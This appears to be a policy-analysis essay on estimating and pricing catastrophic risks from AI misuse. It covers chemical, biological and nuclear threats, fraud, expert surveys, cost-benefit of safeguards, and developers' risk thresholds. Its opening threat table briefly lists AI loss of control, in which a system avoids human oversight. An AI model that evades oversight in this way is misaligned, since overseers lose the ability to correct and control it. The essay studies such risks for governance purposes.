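The nuclear row below is based on models published by Bunn and Mueller. The other rows are suggested starting points for an analyst and don't come from published risk models.

| Threat | Baseline evidence | Likely bottleneck | Factor AI could change | Weakest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Hundreds of mostly small attacks | Making an agent that could kill many people | Technical success | Chance of a very large attack |
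| Nuclear terrorism | A few attempts, no attack | Getting nuclear material | Building a weapon; number of attempts | Chance of getting the material |
| Radiological weapons | A few dozen recorded events | Getting radioactive material | Public reaction | Economic disruption |
| Biological attacks by groups | A few cases | Combining skill with secrecy | Technical success of the team | Whether a particular group will try |
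| Biological attacks by states | Past programmes, much of the evidence secret | Willingness to use the weapon | Discovery of new agents; cost of a programme | Intentions, especially in war |
| Fraud | Annual reports of losses | Winning the victim's trust | Number of people contacted; share who pay | Losses that nobody reports |
| Manipulation | Experiments on persuasion | Changing what people do | Reach and persuasiveness | Harm to society |
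| Loss of control | None without AI | Avoiding human oversight | All of them | Whether a system would try |

Fraud suits the method best because forecasters can check their answers every year. Chemical weapons are the next best fit, provided the analyst treats large attacks separately. For nuclear and radiological weapons, the method helps show that AI may not affect the main obstacle. However, Bunn's and Mueller's results are a good reason to distrust any single figure for the total risk.

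### Asking about many risks at once

A survey can cover all these threats, and the diffuse ones that SaferAI leaves out, by asking people about each risk directly. This is much faster than building a model for each. Two recent surveys used this approach, and their results are hard to reconcile.

In the first, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives about a 16% chance by 2031.

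The institute also asked about a catastrophe related to AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years:

| Deadline | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's answers. The institute describes the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before one this large could happen.

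The second survey produced far higher estimates for harms that sound similar. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. For 18 of them, the average estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was above 10% if governments and companies carried on as they were. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

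The panel's average probabilities were above 10% for 18 risks and above 5% for the other six. Added together, these averages imply that the experts expected more than two of the 24 risks to turn catastrophic within about five years. Overlap between the risks would change the chance that at least one happens, but not this expected number.

The definition of a catastrophe explains part of the difference. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, gives more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy as examples. The damage apparently doesn't have to come from a single event. A 20% rise in ordinary cybercrime could cause more than $100 billion in damage in one year, though most people wouldn't call that a catastrophe. For fraud, a 10% chance of catastrophe might even be too low. By contrast, a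 catastrophe as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it would kill more than 800 million people.

The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone with no opinion who spread it evenly would give catastrophe 20%. The study also reports means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. Many of the experts co-wrote the paper, though it is hard to say whether that raised or lowered the estimates.

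The MIT study is therefore better evidence of which risks experts rank highest than of how likely any of them is. Even the ranking is hard to apply to misuse, because a single category covers cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and all CBRN weapons. An expert worried only about hacking and one worried only about epidemics could give that category the same score. A company could learn from the ranking that weapons and cyberattacks are a concern, but not whether to spend more on virology testing or on finding software flaws.

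The Forecasting Research Institute's questions are more precise, and its respondents' reasons are useful for choosing what to model next. When respondents explained how AI might kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and respondents mentioned transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon less often. If they are right, a company that models only deliberate attacks will miss some of the most likely ways for its AI systems to cause a disaster.

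## Using risk estimates to set thresholds and choose safeguards

A company with a risk estimate still has to decide whether the risk is too high and how much to spend on reducing it. To do that, it has to compare possible deaths with money, a stated limit or the cost of a safeguard.

### Putting a price on expected deaths

Righetti estimates that laboratory and planning help from AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers. He multiplies this by $8.75 million, a value that he takes from US government guidance and adjusts for inflation:

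12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year

He rounds the result to $100 billion.

Economists call the $8.75 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death.

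An American estimate of the value of a life is questionable for an epidemic that would kill people worldwide, because people in richer countries can pay more to avoid danger. Righetti's appendix lists alternatives as low as $1.3 million and labels $3 million as the preferred value, although his calculation uses $8.75 million. The number of deaths is just as uncertain. The estimate of 12,000 deaths is a difference between medians, and using means would give about 50,000.

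| Value per death | 12,000 deaths a year | 50,000 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | $16 billion | $65 billion |
| $3 million | $36 billion | $150 billion |
| $8.75 million | $105 billion | $440 billion |

These totals leave out lost economic output, which would add about $7 billion a year for 12,000 deaths, based on the appendix's estimate of $0.57 million per death. Righetti sensibly reports deaths separately, so readers who disagree with the dollar value he assigns to each death can use their own.

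### A yearly average is not an event

Righetti then compares his result with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on extreme risks. Under that policy, harm is severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches "hundreds of billions of dollars". He concludes that his AI scenario meets this definition.

The dollar comparison doesn't work. His summary gives OpenAI's threshold as $100 billion, which is less than the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition. His $105 billion is also a value placed on lives, whereas the definition refers to economic damage, and his figures imply only about $7 billion of that a year. He didn't need to convert deaths into dollars, since the definition has a separate test for deaths.

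But the 12,000 deaths are a long-run average. An epidemic in his model kills at least 10,000 people, so any epidemic would count as severe harm, with or without AI. OpenAI's definition specifies how bad an outcome must be but not how likely, so the relevant output is the annual chance of an epidemic, which rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. Someone still has to decide whether an increase of 0.9 percentage points is acceptable.

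Comparing average harm with a threshold set for a single event can mislead in either direction. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing 10 million people amounts to only 10 expected deaths a year, though the event would be a catastrophe. A scam that took $1,000 from each of 200 million people would cost $200 billion without any single large event.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, is clearer on this point. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An analyst can estimate the annual chance of such an incident without averaging anything. The dollar threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework, so an attack could easily count under this framework but not under that one.

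Righetti also places his estimates on a chart adapted from the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies. On this chart, AI moves the risk into a more worrying category. This is a better comparison because the chart shows likelihood and impact separately. However, the Register covers harm to the UK, which has less than 1% of the world's population, so an epidemic that killed 10,000 people worldwide might kill fewer than 100 there. Also, the 90% credible interval for the annual chance in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to nearly 13%, which could cover several categories.

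### What a safeguard is worth

A safeguard usually lowers one factor, but its value depends on all the others. Suppose attackers attempt four attacks a year, each of which would kill 100,000 people if it succeeded. Each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI and a 1 in 2,000 chance with a new model. Expected deaths are 40 a year without AI and 200 if every attacker uses the model.

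The company could add a filter that stops three quarters of the attackers from getting the model's help, leaving them with the lower chance of success. The government could make suppliers screen their orders, which would stop 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Expected deaths a year would be:

| | No screening | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 40 |
| Filter | 80 | 16 |

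If suppliers do not screen orders, the filter prevents 120 deaths a year, a benefit of $1.05 billion at $8.75 million per death. If they do, it prevents only 24, a benefit of $210 million. If the filter costs $300 million a year, including the legitimate research it hinders, it is worth buying only when suppliers do not screen orders.

If screening costs $400 million a year, each safeguard is worth its cost on its own, but screening alone is a better choice than buying both. Counting the remaining deaths, the total cost is $750 million a year with screening alone and $840 million with both. But a company that relies on this result is depending on the government to make screening work. If screening doesn't work, the company will have gone without a filter worth more than $1 billion a year.

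The result also depends on how often people attempt attacks. With 12 attempts a year instead of four, the filter would prevent 72 deaths even with screening in place. Preventing those deaths would be worth $630 million, so the company should buy the filter.

### Which study would change the decision

Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and the evaluations that would have the greatest impact. Those evaluations may not address the largest uncertainties, because a study can greatly improve an estimate without affecting what anyone should do.

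Suppose screening is in place and the company is deciding whether to buy the $300 million filter. The number of attempts is uncertain, with a 90% chance of two a year and a 10% chance of 22, for an average of four. The filter would be worth $105 million in the first case and $1,155 million in the second, or $210 million on average, so the company should not buy it without further evidence. If a study revealed the true number, the company would buy the filter only if the number was 22, and would then gain $855 million. Since there is a 10% chance of this, the study is worth up to about $86 million for each year the company uses the result.

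Suppose the company could instead run a laboratory trial to measure how much the model helps, and that an attacker's chance of success with the model is equally likely to be 0.04% or 0.06%. The filter would be worth $158 million in the first case and $263 million in the second. Both are below $300 million, so the trial on its own could not change the decision and would be worth nothing for this purpose.

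In Righetti's model, the most uncertain factor is how many people would try to start an epidemic. If the rate were thirty times lower than he estimates, the 12,000 additional deaths would fall to 400, a loss of $3.5 billion a year at the value he assigns to each death. A safeguard that prevented half of those 400 deaths for $100 million a year would still be well worth its cost. A company therefore has no reason to wait for better evidence about how many people would try before adopting a cheap and effective safeguard. It would need that evidence for a more expensive decision, such as withholding a model that would bring $10 billion a year in benefits.

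### Whose risk counts when similar models exist

Marginal risk also depends on what attackers could use instead. Suppose three companies have equally capable models without safeguards, and expected deaths rise from 40 to 200 a year once any of the models is available. The first company to release its model adds 160 deaths a year, and the other two add none. If each company assumes that the other two will release theirs, all three will calculate a marginal risk of zero, although together they add 160 deaths a year.

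A regulator should therefore estimate the combined effect of all similar models. A company deciding on its own release, however, needs to know what difference that release makes, and the comparison has to include timing and access. If a rival would release an equivalent model in six months anyway, releasing now adds 80 deaths. An attacker could readily use an open-weight model instead, since anyone can download and run it and its developer cannot recall it, but a rival model with strong safeguards would be a poor substitute.

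Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That can be reasonable for a single release, but if every company follows the same rule, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, uses similar reasoning. Developers who sign it can skip independent outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks and must not create a materially different risk scenario.

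The Code, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, also exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. But a model can be weaker overall and still better at virology, so the comparison should cover the dangerous capability itself.

Comparing each model only with the one before can hide a large total increase. If each release raises the risk by 10%, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6. The Code partly prevents this by requiring that the model used for comparison either went on the market before the Code was published or passed a full assessment. OpenAI instead measures how much more its models help with biological and chemical weapons than the tools available in 2021 did. That comparison shows how much AI has changed the danger, but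 not how much one more release adds when other models already offer the same help. A good assessment would report both the total change and the amount added by the new release.

### What developers have to estimate

The safety chapter's lead drafters describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

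Much of what the Code requires resembles the method described here. Developers must write risk scenarios, model how each could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The Code lists the number and motivation of malicious actors among the factors that can affect risk. Developers must also predict when they will reach their next risk tier, and can use probability distributions and combined forecasts.

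However, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* allows risk estimates to be ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. Developers normally have to define their risk tiers by capabilities, and they may also include risk estimates. They must leave a safety margin and explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, but they choose the acceptable level themselves. A developer could therefore comply without publishing a probability of harm.

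OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it defines the tiers in its framework by what a model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the middle tier if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat. The definition doesn't include how many more novices would have to succeed. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

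Google DeepMind's (2025) framework also uses capability levels and refers to "expected harm at severe scale". This phrase could mean a large average harm or a small chance of a very large event, the same ambiguity that arises in comparing 12,000 expected deaths with OpenAI's definition.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, which assess catastrophic risk based on both its models' capabilities and its safeguards. This is closer to estimating risk, because a very capable model may be fairly safe if its safeguards work. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been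 able to request an outside review of these reports since April.

### A verbal threshold in use

In August 2026, OpenAI showed that a company can act quickly on a threshold without any numbers. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

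A detailed risk model can take a month to build, so waiting for one would have been a mistake. But OpenAI could not use the threshold to calculate how much risk remained after it added safeguards, or how much would be acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, similarly argues that it is very unclear what level of assurance would meet OpenAI's standard that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework now that its models are approaching or reaching the highest thresholds.

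### The dispute over numerical limits

Murray and colleagues want regulators to be able to set limits on risk itself, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Expressing risk in numbers lets people compare AI with other dangers. It also makes mistakes easier to find, because later data can contradict a prediction that losses will rise tenfold more clearly than one that they will rise "significantly".

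A limit on risk can also help set a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator allowed an AI model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In Righetti's risk model, each additional 1% of science graduates who can make a virus adds about 0.03 points, if nothing else changes. The AI model would therefore reach the limit with an uplift of about three percentage points, so Righetti's own threshold of ten points would be too high.

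That answer depends on how many graduates would try. The threshold is 0.3 points at one end of Righetti's 90% interval for their willingness and 32 points at the other. Even if everyone agreed on a threshold of three points, the trial with 153 novices could not have tested it reliably, because the confidence interval for the trial's result was about 17 points wide.

Aviation regulators have much better evidence than is available for AI misuse. Engineers can test parts until they fail, and airlines make millions of flights a year. Unlike metal fatigue, misuse also involves attackers who might look for weaknesses in the rules.

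When the evidence is weak, a company can choose assumptions that put its risk estimate under a limit. If the limit on the annual chance of an epidemic were 1%, Righetti's estimate of 1.05% for his AI scenario would exceed it, but his reviewers' median of 0.6% would not. Righetti's own estimate would fall to 0.70% if he assumed that 4% of graduates succeed in the laboratory instead of 11%. All three figures are defensible, so a company could meet the limit without lying. It could also get under the limit by leaving out some kinds of attacker or by comparing its model with a dangerous rival.

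This is a strong argument against a single numerical threshold, but verbal thresholds are at least as easy to manipulate. A company can always decide that its AI model's help is not yet "meaningful", and outsiders have no calculation to check. If the company publishes a risk model, they can find the assumption that determined the result.

One compromise is to use broad categories. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues in which each likelihood band covers orders of magnitude. Such wide bands avoid false precision, but a company whose estimate is close to a boundary still has a reason to shift it into the neighboring band.

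A better rule would make uncertainty count against the developer. For example, a regulator could require 90% confidence that the annual chance is below 1%. Righetti's scenario and his reviewers' estimate would both fail, so the outcome would no longer depend on which central estimate the regulator used. About half of Righetti's distribution is above 1%. The reviewers' median is only 0.6%, but their range extends to 3.3%, and a lognormal distribution fitted to that range has about a 30% chance of exceeding the limit.

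Under this rule, a developer could still pass by making its ranges too narrow, so people it does not employ should set them. Those people would need access to evidence that the developer and intelligence agencies keep private, particularly about how many people attempt attacks.
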